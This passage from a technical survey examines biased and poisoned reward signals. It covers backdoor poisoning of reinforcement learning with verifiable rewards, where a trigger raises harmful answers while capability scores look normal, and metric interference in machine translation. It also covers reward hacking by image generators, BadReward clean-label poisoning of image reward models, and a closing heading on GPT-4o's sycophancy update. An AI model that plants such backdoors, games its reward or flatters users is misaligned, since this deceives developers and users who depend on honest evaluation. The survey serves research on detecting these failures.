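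Guo and colleagues tested five models from the Qwen2.5, Mistral and Llama 3 families on the three kinds of problem. When the trigger was present, the poisoned policies gave harmful responses 60.5% to 76.3% of the time, compared with 10.7% to 25.8% for policies trained on clean problems. Without the trigger, the poisoned policies' safety scores were within 0.6 points of the clean policies'.

Part of the effect comes from the trigger's own instructions. On HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, adding the trigger raised the original Qwen2.5-7B model's rate of harmful responses from 23% to 31%. After training on the poisoned data, the rate was 64.5%.

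A developer who used the same kind of check for evaluation would have seen a normal training run, because the poisoned policies scored within 1.4 points of the clean ones on mathematics, science and coding. Even a check that always judges the solution correctly can't detect the harmful text that comes with it. To find that text, the developer would need a judge of harmfulness and, as with a poisoned reward model, a prompt that contains the trigger.

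Guo and colleagues also compared ways of planting a backdoor. Supervised fine-tuning needed the fewest poisoned examples, about 50, but it damaged the policy's general performance. RLHF was the hardest to attack. Even with both the reward model and the training prompts poisoned, the reward was too weak to change the policy much. This fits Rando and Tramèr's finding that the backdoor did not survive PPO when the poisoning was weaker. A weakness of the attack on verifiable rewards is that its trigger is a long set of instructions, which a filter could detect more easily than a single word.

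## Machine translation: metrics that select data and then grade the result

Translation researchers use automatic scorers, called metrics, to choose training data, to pick a system's final output and to grade the result. As far as anyone knows, no attacker has tampered with these metrics, so their biases are accidental. Several of the studies include human ratings, which show how far a reused metric's scores can diverge from human judgments.

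### Metrics that work like reward models

Older metrics compare a machine translation with a reference translation, usually written by a person. BLEU counts the short sequences of words that they share, and chrF does the same with characters. These lexical metrics need no training, but they give a good translation a lower score if it uses different words from the reference.

Learned metrics are neural networks trained to predict human ratings. COMET and BLEURT score a translation using a reference translation. Quality estimation (QE) metrics, such as CometKiwi, need only the source text and the translation. MetricX and xCOMET work with or without a reference.

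A quality estimation (QE) metric works like a reward model, with the source text as the prompt and the translation as the answer. But QE metrics mostly learn from ratings of single translations, so their scores are more comparable across source texts than a Bradley-Terry model's scores are across prompts.

### Metric interference

Metric interference, or MINT, means using the same metric, or a related one, both to build a system and to evaluate it. The term comes from Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*. They write an ordinary evaluation as

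$$\hat{q} = \mathcal{M}(x, h(x), r)$$

where x is the source text, h(x) the system's translation, r the reference and $\mathcal{M}$ the metric. If a metric $\mathcal{M}'$ has already influenced the translation, the evaluation becomes

$$\hat{q} = \mathcal{M}(x, h(x; \mathcal{M}'), r)$$

Interference occurs when $\mathcal{M}'$ is the same metric as $\mathcal{M}$, or when the two agree for reasons unrelated to human judgement.

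In direct interference, the metric chooses among finished translations, as in best-of-N sampling. In indirect interference, it changes the system's weights θ, which gives h(x; θ($\mathcal{M}$)). Filtering training data, rejection sampling and PPO are all indirect. Pombal and colleagues expected direct interference to distort scores more. In direct interference, the metric picks the translations it will grade, whereas its indirect influence may be lost in training.

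Reinforcement learning can produce the indirect kind. In *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation*, Tan, Mitani and colleagues (2025) reproduced a method that trains Qwen2.5 models by GRPO with a version of CometKiwi as the reward. On English–Chinese, the 7-billion-parameter policy beat an ordinary Qwen2.5-7B on three other learned metrics but scored lower on BLEU (27.8 against 35.2). Nobody rated these translations, so some of the difference in BLEU may come from harmless changes of wording. A 3-billion-parameter policy trained the same way did worse than the ordinary model on every metric.

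### Filtering the training data

To test indirect interference, Pombal and colleagues trained Gemma models with 2 billion parameters on 80,000 example translations from a pool of 10 million. Three training sets contained the examples scored highest by CometKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX respectively, and a fourth was picked at random. Some of the English–Chinese results are below. Lower MetricX scores are better because MetricX measures errors.

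| Training data chosen by | chrF | COMET | CometKiwi | xCOMET (QE) | MetricX (QE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 24.36 | 76.78 | 67.79 | 69.47 | 3.93 |
| CometKiwi | 26.57 | 79.28 | 72.99 | 73.23 | 2.59 |
| xCOMET | 26.13 | 77.51 | 68.54 | 74.75 | 3.30 |
| MetricX | 24.04 | 78.74 | 72.08 | 73.81 | 2.44 |

Each of the three metrics gave its best score to the model trained on its own selection. The selections had little in common. CometKiwi and MetricX shared about 6% of their examples. xCOMET and MetricX shared about 30 examples, whereas two random samples would have shared about 640.

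Pombal and colleagues used nine metrics, including BLEU, BLEURT and both versions of xCOMET and MetricX, and 25 of the 27 comparisons with a random sample favoured the filtered data. CometKiwi's selection improved all nine scores in all four translation directions they tested. BLEU and chrF share no training data with CometKiwi, so their higher scores are good evidence that the gain was real.

Self-preference mattered more in deciding which filter was best. CometKiwi scored its own selection 0.9 points above MetricX's, while MetricX scored its own selection higher. The gain was real, but using the same metric to select data and grade the result inflated it. The size of the inflation is unknown because the experiment had no human ratings.

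Results for the other directions are less consistent. Selecting the English–German data with xCOMET lowered chrF from 50.75 to 39.61 and COMET from 69.34 to 65.46, but raised xCOMET's own score from 61.23 to 63.00. A team that checked only xCOMET would have seen a small improvement in a model that was probably worse. Trying all three filters would have prevented this mistake, because xCOMET gave much higher scores to the models trained on the other two filters' selections. For German–English, xCOMET and MetricX both scored the model trained on their own selection below the one trained on random data, so indirect interference was evidently too weak to hide every bad selection.

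### Choosing the translation with the metric

Direct interference is common in translation because of a method called minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding. The system samples a set C of candidate translations, and the metric scores each candidate as if every member of the set were its reference. The system then outputs the candidate with the highest average:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{c \in C} \; \frac{1}{|C|} \sum_{c' \in C} \mathcal{M}(x, c, c')$$

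With 20 candidates, this takes 400 scores for each source text. The selected translation is the one that best matches the system's typical output, as measured by the metric. The usual baseline is greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token without using a metric.

Pombal and colleagues applied MBR to 20 candidates from Tower-v2-7B, a language model specialized in translation. These English–Chinese results use the reference-based version of MetricX.

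| Output chosen by | chrF | COMET | BLEURT | CometKiwi | MetricX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 43.23 | 87.22 | 72.89 | 81.23 | 1.40 |
| MBR with chrF | 43.45 | 87.15 | 72.78 | 81.16 | 1.42 |
| MBR with COMET | 39.75 | 88.38 | 72.55 | 81.95 | 1.30 |
| MBR with BLEURT | 38.91 | 87.06 | 74.33 | 81.65 | 1.29 |

Selecting translations with COMET raised the COMET score by more than a point. When ordinary systems differ by that much, people prefer the higher-scoring one more than 90% of the time, according to earlier research that Pombal and colleagues cite. But chrF fell by 3.5 points. COMET and BLEURT each scored the other's selections slightly below greedy decoding, though the two metrics agreed in the other three translation directions.

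A lower chrF score doesn't prove that the translations got worse, since MBR may have selected translations with different wording. Pombal and colleagues therefore examined an improvement made without COMET, by replacing the 7-billion-parameter Tower model with the 70-billion one. COMET and chrF then agreed on the direction of change for more than 70% of the individual translations. Under COMET selection they agreed for about 63%, and for roughly a third COMET rose while chrF fell. Even where chrF hadn't changed, COMET was almost 2 points higher on average.

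Language models that act as judges had the same problem. On Chinese–English, selecting translations with Prometheus 2 raised the average Prometheus 2 rating from 3.54 to 4.06, and selecting with InstructScore raised the InstructScore average from −6.07 to −4.86. Each judge also scored the other's selection slightly above greedy decoding, so checking one judge with the other would have suggested an improvement. COMET and chrF scored both selections below greedy decoding.

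The distortion also appeared when COMET was compared with human scores from the 2024 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), whose annual contest compares systems on the same texts. One entrant, a 70-billion-parameter Tower model, used COMET for MBR. COMET overstated this model's advantage over other systems relative to the human scores, much as it had relative to chrF. Automatic metrics, unlike the human raters, ranked the model first in all 11 language pairs.

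### When people compare selected and ordinary translations

Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, tested selection on a larger scale. They sampled 128 translations of each text from Gemini 1.0 Pro and used 17 metrics to choose among them, either by MBR or, for QE metrics, by taking the highest score. Human raters then scored 400 passages for each of six language pairs using professional-style error annotation, with the same rater marking every version of a passage.

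In the human evaluation, selecting translations with a single metric generally did not beat greedy decoding. Four of the selections were significantly worse, including MetricX on Chinese–English. Yet other learned metrics scored these translations significantly higher than the greedy ones. Averaged over all the languages, selecting with MetricX's QE version raised the score from the largest xCOMET model from 82.3 to 84.4 and the score from the largest CometKiwi model from 76.8 to 78.3. Evaluating with a metric not used for selection was therefore not enough to reveal the problem.

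In one example, a customer had called to ask whether an order had shipped, and in the Chinese text the seller replied "not yet" and could ship it in the afternoon. MetricX and xCOMET both selected a translation in which the item is out of stock. It reads well, and both metrics scored it above the greedy translation, but the rater gave it 10 penalty points for accuracy. CometKiwi and COMET scored it lower. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that MBR with MetricX is prone to this because it compares candidates with each other without using the source, so a fluent mistake that many candidates share can be selected.

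Choosing the translation with the best average rank across several metrics gave the best results, and it beat greedy decoding in the human evaluation. This method is the translation equivalent of a reward model ensemble.

Earlier studies found that people did prefer translations selected by a single metric. Kovacs and colleagues think that systems have since become so fluent that selecting with a metric that favors fluency leaves less room for improvement. Tan and colleagues' results fit that explanation. They used CometKiwi to pick the best of up to 1,024 translations from Qwen2.5 models, and four bilingual annotators rated 50 English–Japanese passages for each model size on a 100-point scale.

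| Model size | Human score, one sample | Human score, best of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 45.7 | 62.2 |
| 7 billion | 44.7 | 67.4 |
| 14 billion | 60.2 | 69.8 |
| 32 billion | 67.1 | 73.0 |
| 72 billion | 69.4 | 74.6 |

Human raters confirmed a gain at every model size, and the smaller models gained most. The baseline was easier to beat than the Gemini study's because it was a single random sample, which is usually worse than a greedy translation. BLEU and chrF++, a variant of chrF, did not reflect all of the improvement. Their scores stopped rising at around 16 to 32 candidates and never ranked a small model above a larger one, though the human raters did. A lexical metric is useful because its errors differ from a learned metric's, but it can't replace human raters.

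The English–Icelandic results were very different. All the learned metrics rose steadily with the number of candidates, but chrF++ dropped for every model except the largest. The selected translations contained more and more Chinese. For one English sentence, the single sample was broken Icelandic with a CometKiwi score of 0.30, while the highest-scoring of 1,024 samples was almost entirely Chinese and scored 0.80. CometKiwi scored translation quality without accounting for whether the text was in the right language, and the learned metrics used for grading had the same flaw.

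### Why a different judge may still be a related one

Learned metrics tend to share errors because researchers train them on similar human ratings and build them on similar networks. A related metric's score can therefore rise while true quality falls, as with the half-biased judge in the quotation example. Selecting Tower's translations with BLEURT distorted the relationship between COMET and chrF in the same direction as selecting them with COMET, though less strongly.

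Overall correlation is a poor way to find a metric unrelated to the one used for selection. On ordinary English–Chinese translations, COMET's scores correlated more strongly with chrF (0.67) than with CometKiwi (0.56), but selecting translations by COMET score raised CometKiwi scores and lowered chrF scores. The relationship that matters is whether two metrics make the same mistakes on the translations that selection favours, and few ordinary translations are of that kind.

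Evaluation can also be biased when one language model generates the training data for another. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes this bias when the judge is the same model as the data generator, a descendant of it or a member of the same family. The trained model picks up the generator's style, and the judge gives that style higher scores.

GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. Two students, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B, were then fine-tuned separately on each set of answers. Both students started from versions without instruction training, because that training might have included other models' output. The three models that wrote the training answers then judged the students by comparing their answers on two public benchmarks.

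The preference leakage score measures how much each judge favours its own student. For one student, let $w_{\text{own}}$ be the win rate that its author awards and $w_{\text{other}}$ the win rate that the rival judge awards. The excess is

$$\frac{w_{\text{own}} - \bar{w}}{\bar{w}}, \qquad \bar{w} = \frac{w_{\text{own}} + w_{\text{other}}}{2}$$

and the score averages this over the two students in a comparison. If each student won 60% of the time with its own author and 40% with the rival, the score would be 20%.

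| Authors and judges | Mistral-7B | Qwen-2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

Both large effects involve Gemini. The near-zero result for GPT-4o and Llama doesn't show that those two judges are unbiased, because the score only measures disagreement between them. If both overrated the same student by the same amount, the score would be zero.

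Li and colleagues then varied the relationship between the author model and the judge, using Mistral and the GPT-4o and Gemini pair. Leakage averaged 23.6% when the author and judge were the same model, and 19% to 22% when the author had learned from the judge's answers. It averaged 8.9% when the judge came from the same series as the author, and 2.8% when the judge was an older model from the same company. Mixing in other data reduced leakage proportionally, but they found no safe threshold.

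The student's training method mattered even more. Leakage fell to 5.2% when the related model only labelled which of two answers was better and the student trained on those labels with DPO. This is closer to a reward model's usual role, because the judge chooses between answers and doesn't write them.

When asked directly to identify their own student models, the judges did about as well as guessing. But a small classifier could tell which of the three teacher models had trained a student 82% of the time, so the students' answers did contain identifiable traits. When another model rewrote the answers in a different style, leakage between GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Asking a judge to identify its own student therefore doesn't test whether its grades are independent.

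### Correcting a score with MINTADJUST

Pombal and colleagues also tried to correct the interfering metric's score with MINTADJUST, a method that needs no new human ratings. It learns to predict COMET's score from the scores of several other metrics, using translations from systems that COMET did not influence. For the affected system, it replaces COMET's actual score with this prediction. If translations with similar chrF and MetricX scores usually get 85 from COMET, but COMET gives the selected translation 88, MINTADJUST records about 85.

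They tested it on the Tower entrant from WMT24, with chrF, CometKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX as the inputs. The measure was soft pairwise accuracy. For every pair of systems, it compares how confident the metric and the human raters are that one is better, and averages

$$1 - |p^{h} - p^{m}|$$

where $p^h$ and $p^m$ are the p-values from the human scores and the metric. A metric that ranks every pair with the same confidence as people gets 1, and one that confidently reverses them gets 0. AUTORANK, one of the baselines, averages several metrics after putting them on a common scale.

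| Score used for ranking | Tower against all systems | Tower against the strongest systems |
|---|---|---|
| COMET, which did the selecting | 0.8277 | 0.6775 |
| MetricX | 0.8219 | 0.6522 |
| xCOMET | 0.8199 | 0.6476 |
| AUTORANK | 0.8199 | 0.6476 |
| MINTADJUST | 0.8278 | 0.6846 |

Switching from COMET to another learned metric made the rankings slightly worse, even though COMET had chosen the translations. MINTADJUST matched COMET across all systems and did slightly better on the strongest ones (GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro). About 60% of that improvement came from one language pair, Japanese–Chinese, where accuracy rose from 0.22 to 0.27, so the corrected score still mostly disagreed with the human raters. For English–Ukrainian, the correction lowered accuracy across all systems from 0.81 to 0.72.

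The choice of inputs made a larger difference. With only reference-based metrics, accuracy against all systems rose to 0.85, and to 0.87 when the method learned from every other available system. With only lexical metrics, it fell to 0.61. Pombal and colleagues compared these variants on the same test data, so the best figure is probably somewhat too high.

MINTADJUST assumes that the evaluator knows which metric interfered and has translations from systems built without that metric. It also assumes the other metrics are less distorted. If they all reward the same flaw, the predicted score will too. The correction can also remove credit for a real improvement that COMET detects and the other metrics miss.

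### Automatic and human rankings at WMT in 2025 and 2026

*Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) presents an automatic ranking made by averaging scores from three learned metrics and two language models, GPT-4.1 and Command A, which graded translations with a prompt called GEMBA-ESA. The WMT25 organizers included the language models partly to reduce the advantage of systems that select their output with a metric, but some entrants had already used GEMBA-ESA as a reward model. The organizers warned that the ranking could be biased and said that human evaluation would replace it.

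*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that Shy-hunyuan-MT, a 7-billion-parameter system, came first in the automatic ranking for all but one language pair but was considerably below the best systems in the human evaluation. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best system overall and won in 14 language pairs.

The separate scores for English–Egyptian Arabic show how the average went wrong. MetricX scores are negated here, so higher is better in every row.

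| Judge | Shy-hunyuan-MT | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi | 0.658 | 0.552 |
| xCOMET | 0.388 | 0.267 |
| MetricX | −5.7 | −7.6 |
| Command A | 76.3 | 79.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.0 | 84.5 |

All three learned metrics favoured Shy-hunyuan-MT and both language models favoured Gemini. The average put Gemini eighth. Averaging works best when the judges' errors are unrelated, but similar metrics can share the same errors, and the average then counts those errors three times. Interference would produce this pattern, although the scores alone don't establish that anyone tuned Shy-hunyuan-MT on these metrics. Its scores also partly reflected real quality, since human raters placed it in the top group among the smaller open systems for ten language pairs.

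Ten language pairs at WMT26 had no human references, so Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (*In the Blind*, 2026) built substitutes from machine translations. Seven models produced up to 26 candidates for each of 3,277 documents, and an early version of the selector picked the candidate with the best average rank from MetricX and CometKiwi. The metrics therefore influence the reference, r in Pombal and colleagues' notation. Any bias in their choices carries over to every evaluation that uses those references, including evaluations of systems developed without the metrics.

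A language identification program flagged 154 of the selected documents as being in the wrong language, and 145 of these flags were correct. Of 198 documents that should have been in Kazakh, 51 were in Russian. Of 198 that should have been in Belarusian, 50 were in Ukrainian and 13 in Russian. xCOMET, which the team also ran, didn't detect these errors either. Subtracting a penalty for the wrong language removed all 154 documents and barely worsened the MetricX score, so the metrics had scored fluent translations in the wrong language almost as well as correct ones.

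Across the whole pool of new candidates, the three metrics agreed closely, with correlations of 0.79 to 0.87, but mostly because they all separated usable translations from broken ones. Kanojia and colleagues also checked the metrics against human ratings from WMT25. On the translations that people had rated best, the correlation with the human scores was 0.50 for MetricX, 0.17 for xCOMET and 0.07 for CometKiwi. A selector chooses mainly among good candidates, where these metrics are least reliable.

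The final selector used MetricX with the language penalty, and human raters later scored its choices on a 100-point scale. The new references matched the strongest systems in the contest where the selector had kept a translation from one of the leading commercial models, but scored as much as 17 points below those systems elsewhere.

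## Image generators trained and graded on the same preference score

Researchers who build text-to-image models use preference scores, which are reward models for images. They use a few public scores both as training rewards and as published measures of quality, much as machine translation researchers use metrics.

### Four public scores and their uses

ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2 date from 2023. Their developers collected human choices between images generated from the same prompt, then fine-tuned CLIP or BLIP, two models that relate images to text, to predict those choices. HPSv3 starts from Qwen2-VL, a much larger vision-language model. *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) compares all four.

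| Score | Starting model | Human comparisons in its dataset | Correlation with people's ranking of generators | Accuracy on HPSv3's test pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | BLIP | 137,000 | 0.77 | 58.6% |
| PickScore | CLIP | 584,000 | 0.81 | 65.6% |
| HPSv2 | CLIP | 798,000 | 0.87 | 65.3% |
| HPSv3 | Qwen2-VL-7B | 1.17 million | 0.94 | 76.9% |

HPSv2 picked the image people preferred in 65% of pairs, yet it ranked whole generators much as people did. Random errors on single images largely cancel when scores are averaged over many images. Reinforcement learning, however, depends on comparisons between single images. HPSv3's accuracy also benefits from test pairs drawn from its own dataset. On ImageReward's test pairs, its accuracy was 66.8%, slightly below that of MPS, an older preference score.

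*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) lists many training methods that use preference scores. The ImageReward paper introduced both a score and a way to train generators on it. DRaFT used HPSv2 and PickScore, DanceGRPO used an updated HPSv2, and Flow-GRPO used PickScore. Other papers report the same scores as evidence of quality. For example, *Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses PickScore as an independent quality measure.

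Ma and colleagues used HPSv3 both to select images and to measure the results in the same experiment. Their selection method generates a batch of images, keeps the one with the highest HPSv3 score, adds noise to it and starts the next batch from the result. The HPSv3 score rose from 11.59 in the first round to 12.84 in the fourth, and they chose four rounds based on these figures. Using the same score for selection and evaluation is direct metric interference, so the rise is weak evidence that the images improved.

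### HPSv2 and the oversaturated images

Wang and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev, an open image generator, using GRPO with HPSv2 as the reward. The HPSv2 score rose throughout training, but from about step 160 the images became severely oversaturated. When they instead used UnifiedReward, a score based on a vision-language model, the images gradually became unnaturally dark as the reward kept rising.

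They also evaluated the trained generators with other measures. The last column is Pref-GRPO, their proposed remedy.

| Measure | Original | Trained on HPSv2 | Trained on UnifiedReward | Pref-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 22.42 | 22.62 | 22.88 | 23.02 |
| ImageReward | 1.27 | 1.34 | 1.38 | 1.44 |
| Aesthetic Score | 6.13 | 6.20 | 6.31 | 6.52 |
| UnifiedReward | 3.04 | 3.09 | 3.14 | 3.26 |
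| UniGenBench | 61.30 | 58.77 | 63.62 | 69.46 |
| GenEval | 62.92 | 59.31 | 67.28 | 70.53 |
| T2I-CompBench | 48.17 | 46.77 | 50.20 | 51.85 |

The first four rows show general quality scores, all of which rose after training on HPSv2. Wang and colleagues call PickScore, ImageReward and Aesthetic Score independent because none of them was a training reward. A team that relied on these three would still have concluded that HPSv2 training had worked.

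Scores fell in the last three rows, which test whether the image contains what the prompt asked for. On T2I-CompBench, the scores for colour, shape and texture improved, while those for spatial arrangement and counting got worse. UniGenBench uses Gemini 2.5 Pro to check specific details of each image. In a test of 400 such checks, Gemini's answers matched the majority of five human annotators 83% of the time.

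Training on UnifiedReward raised all seven measures even though the images became darker. The higher scores may still be accurate, since a dark image can match its prompt better than a bright one. But a developer relying only on these measures would miss the unrequested change in style.

Wang and colleagues trace the problem to how GRPO scales its training signal. After subtracting the group's average reward from an image's own, it divides by the group's standard deviation to get the image's advantage:

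$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

where r is the reward. Suppose four similar images score 0.281, 0.282, 0.283 and 0.284. Their advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, exactly what they would be if the scores were 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. A difference of a thousandth of a point, perhaps from slightly brighter colours, therefore affects training as much as a difference of a tenth. Wang and colleagues call this an illusory advantage. HPSv2's scores were closer together than UnifiedReward's, and its images deteriorated sooner.

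Pref-GRPO replaces the scores with win rates. A model related to UnifiedReward compares every pair of images in a group of eight, and each image's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. To test win rates without changing the reward model, Wang and colleagues also converted ordinary UnifiedReward scores into win rates. This greatly reduced the darkening, but the UniGenBench score rose only from 63.6 to 64.3.

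That experiment supports the remedy, but the explanation for it looks incomplete, because Pref-GRPO also divides the win rates by their standard deviation. If four images have a clear order, their win rates are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, which produce the same four advantages as before, however small the differences between the images. Win rates do limit the influence of an outlier, which may account for some of the improvement. In a group of eight, an image that scores far above seven nearly equal ones gets an advantage of about 2.65 from its score, but only 1.53 from its win rate.

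Pref-GRPO also did well when Wang and colleagues randomly reversed 10% of the pairwise judgements. Random reversals don't favour any particular feature, so this result is weak evidence of resistance to poisoning.

### Artefacts that most rewards fail to penalize

Hong and colleagues studied a different generator, Janus-Pro, in versions with 1 and 7 billion parameters. They trained it with four different rewards: HPSv2, an object detector called Grounding DINO, a vision-language model that judges whether an image matches its prompt, and HPSv2 combined with the detector. They tracked eight scores during training.

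Training on HPSv2 raised the HPSv2 and aesthetic scores but lowered the prompt-matching scores. Training on the detector or the vision-language model had roughly the opposite effect. PickScore did not rise consistently under any reward, although it had risen along with HPSv2 in the FLUX experiment. Whether a second preference score reveals the problem therefore seems to depend on the generator and the training run.

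The images' faults depended on the reward. HPSv2 led to vivid, oversaturated pictures, and the other two rewards to simple scenes centred on the requested object. All three also led to structural artefacts, such as warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head.

To see why training didn't remove these artefacts, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images, each pairing a normal image with one containing an artefact. HPSv2 scored the normal image higher in 53% of pairs, barely better than chance. Aesthetic Score did so in only 42%, so it more often gave the higher score to the image with the artefact. Grounding DINO scored both images the same in 143 pairs, but when its scores differed, the normal image scored higher 78% of the time. Its main weakness was that it missed artefacts, and a reward that misses artefacts can't train the generator to avoid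 them.

Their remedy, ArtifactReward, is the probability that Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model, answers "no" when asked whether an image contains unrealistic artefacts. They automatically refined the wording of the question using about 200 labelled images. ArtifactReward was 80% accurate on the test pairs, compared with 68% for ImageReward, the best of the existing scores.

Hong and colleagues then added ArtifactReward to the other rewards. They had GPT-4o, which played no part in training, grade the results on the WISE benchmark. These are some of GPT-4o's average grades.

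| Training reward | Realism, 1B | Aesthetics, 1B | Realism, 7B | Aesthetics, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| HPSv2 | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| HPSv2 and ArtifactReward | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.58 |

After HPSv2 training, GPT-4o graded the larger generator's images as more attractive but less realistic, and the overall WISE score fell from 0.469 to 0.451. The smaller generator's aesthetic and realism grades both rose, as did its overall score. It started out much worse, so HPSv2 training may have brought enough real improvement to outweigh the new faults. Adding ArtifactReward increased realism for both generators but somewhat lowered the aesthetic grade, which Hong and colleagues attribute to less exaggerated colours.

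### How the choice of score changes the fault

Ma and colleagues ran their selection method with each of the four public scores. Selecting with PickScore produced oversaturated images that didn't always match the prompt. ImageReward and HPSv2 gave some impressive images but unstable results, and HPSv3 gave the most coherent ones. In a human evaluation of 100 images, people preferred the HPSv3 selections to the ImageReward selections 87% of the time, and also preferred them to the PickScore and HPSv2 selections by a clear margin.

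This human evaluation is much better evidence than the rise in HPSv3's own score. But every image in it was selected using a score, so it doesn't show how much selection improved on ordinary output. It also didn't test training a generator on HPSv3, which could reveal faults that selection does not.

The older scores are poor at judging an image's content. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, tested this by pairing one image with a correct and an incorrect description. HPSv2 was correct on 50.0% of questions about where objects were, PickScore on 50.6% and ImageReward on 52.0%, where guessing would give 50%. HPSv3 was correct on 85.9%.

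These results help explain why FLUX's score for two-dimensional arrangement on T2I-CompBench fell from 28.0 to 22.1. If HPSv2 can't distinguish left from right, training on its score doesn't reward the generator for keeping objects in the right place. PickScore and ImageReward have the same weakness, so they were unlikely to reveal the decline.

Su and colleagues blame the training data. Two images for the same prompt usually differ in style as well as content, so a reward model can predict many human choices from style alone. They also found that Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which they describe as HPSv3's starting model, scored 97.0% on the position questions, and concluded that preference training had weakened its abilities. However, Ma and colleagues say they started from the earlier Qwen2-VL-7B, so part of the gap may come from the difference between versions. Su and colleagues provide better evidence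 by training a smaller Qwen model on preference data, which also weakened its visual reasoning.

To correct this, they mixed ordinary preference pairs with pairs that contain one image and two descriptions. Style can't explain why one description fits better, so the reward model has to learn about content. They then used the new reward model for best-of-N selection and for reinforcement learning, and graded the generators on GenEval, which they hadn't used for either. GenEval scores were on average 4.0% higher with selection and 5.5% higher with reinforcement learning. The new reward model also outperformed HPSv3, which was trained on six times as many preference pairs.

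GenEval is a useful outside check because it tests for specific objects, counts and positions instead of predicting human preferences. But the extra training pairs teach these same skills, so a higher GenEval score doesn't show that the images also look better.

A general preference score can also make damage harder to notice than a narrow reward does. *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* (Han, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a reward for readable text, which ignores the rest of the picture, so people can easily see when the rest deteriorates. PickScore rates the whole picture, so a generator trained on it can move away from realistic images while still producing plausible ones with rising scores.

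Han and colleagues also identify a difference from the earlier quotation example, where training couldn't spread a feature that the policy never produced. Many image generators learn a path that turns random noise into an image, and training can bend that path towards images the original model would never have produced. Han and colleagues prove that a single update can do this under certain conditions, but not that every update does. Training on a biased reward may therefore introduce a feature that was absent from an image generator's original output.

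### BadReward: poisoned images with honest labels

The biases in these experiments were accidental, but *BADREWARD* (Duan, Yao and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack that plants one deliberately. The attacker can contribute images to a preference dataset but can't control how annotators label them. The attacker wants the generator to add a chosen feature, such as glasses, whenever the prompt contains a trigger, such as a mention of someone old.

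The attack exploits the difference between what people see in an image and what a reward model processes. Many reward models use CLIP to convert an image into a list of numbers called features. The attacker slightly alters an ordinary image so that its CLIP features resemble those of a person wearing glasses, then pairs it with a lower-quality image of someone without glasses. When an annotator picks the better image, that choice trains the reward model to favour glasses. Researchers call this clean-label poisoning because the labels are the ones an honest annotator would choose.

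Duan and colleagues poisoned 3% of a dataset of 13,000 pairs, trained reward models on it and used them to train two image generators, Stable Diffusion v1.4 and SD Turbo. They made the poisoned images with three other generators, so the results below are given as ranges. Each result is how often the target feature appeared when a new prompt contained the trigger.

| Trigger and target feature | SD v1.4, clean | SD v1.4, poisoned | SD Turbo, clean | SD Turbo, poisoned |
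|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old person, glasses | 11% | 34–81% | 10% | 80–89% |
| Attractive woman, black skin | 13% | 34–80% | 14% | 41–90% |
| Traffic accident, blood | 8% | 33–67% | 2% | 6–75% |

These results appear to come from poisoned images that openly showed the target feature, so the evidence for the disguised attack is narrower than it looks from the table. Disguising the images weakened the attack. In the glasses test, success on the training prompts fell from 92–100% to 73–83%, still far above the clean rate of about 10%.

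The altered images scored about 0.87 on a measure of structural similarity, where 1 means identical to the original. Duan and colleagues describe the changes as imperceptible, but similarity scores are only indirect evidence of that. A direct test would be to have annotators try to pick out the altered images.

The attack also worked with related triggers. Replacing "old" with "elderly", or "accident" with "wreck", lowered success by 7 to 22 percentage points but left it at least 3.8 times the clean rate. The attack transferred less reliably between generators. Poisoned images made with Stable Diffusion XL raised the rate of blood in SD Turbo's accident scenes only from 2% to 6%. Some attacks had side effects that might reveal them, such as an unexpected comic-book style.

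Duan and colleagues measured success by the share of final images that showed the target feature, and did not use the poisoned reward model to grade them. A poisoned reward model would probably have graded those images highly, since reward models trained on the disguised images scored the attacker's preferred images 0.90 to 0.98 points above the alternatives on a scale from 0 to 1.

An independent preference score might not have exposed the attack with glasses either, because a picture of an old man in glasses can be a good picture. A developer would have to count how often the glasses appear. Unlike the secret word in Rando and Tramèr's experiment, the triggers are ordinary words, so a large set of test prompts would probably contain some of them.

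Duan and colleagues suggest checking the reward against other models, such as BLIP-2, but they did not test this. The check might work against disguised images even if the second model learned from the same poisoned pairs. The disguise targets CLIP's features, so a model that processes images differently might detect only an ordinary face and not learn to favour glasses. The check would offer less protection against images that openly show glasses.

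## OpenAI's goblins and the GPT-4o sycophancy update

OpenAI has published accounts of two accidental biases in ChatGPT. In one, its models began mentioning goblins often. In the other, an update made GPT-4o so agreeable that the company withdrew the update within days. Neither case involved an attacker, unlike the *Best-of-Venom* experiments, and OpenAI does not say that it used one reward model for training, filtering and evaluation in either case.

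### A habit that no evaluation caught

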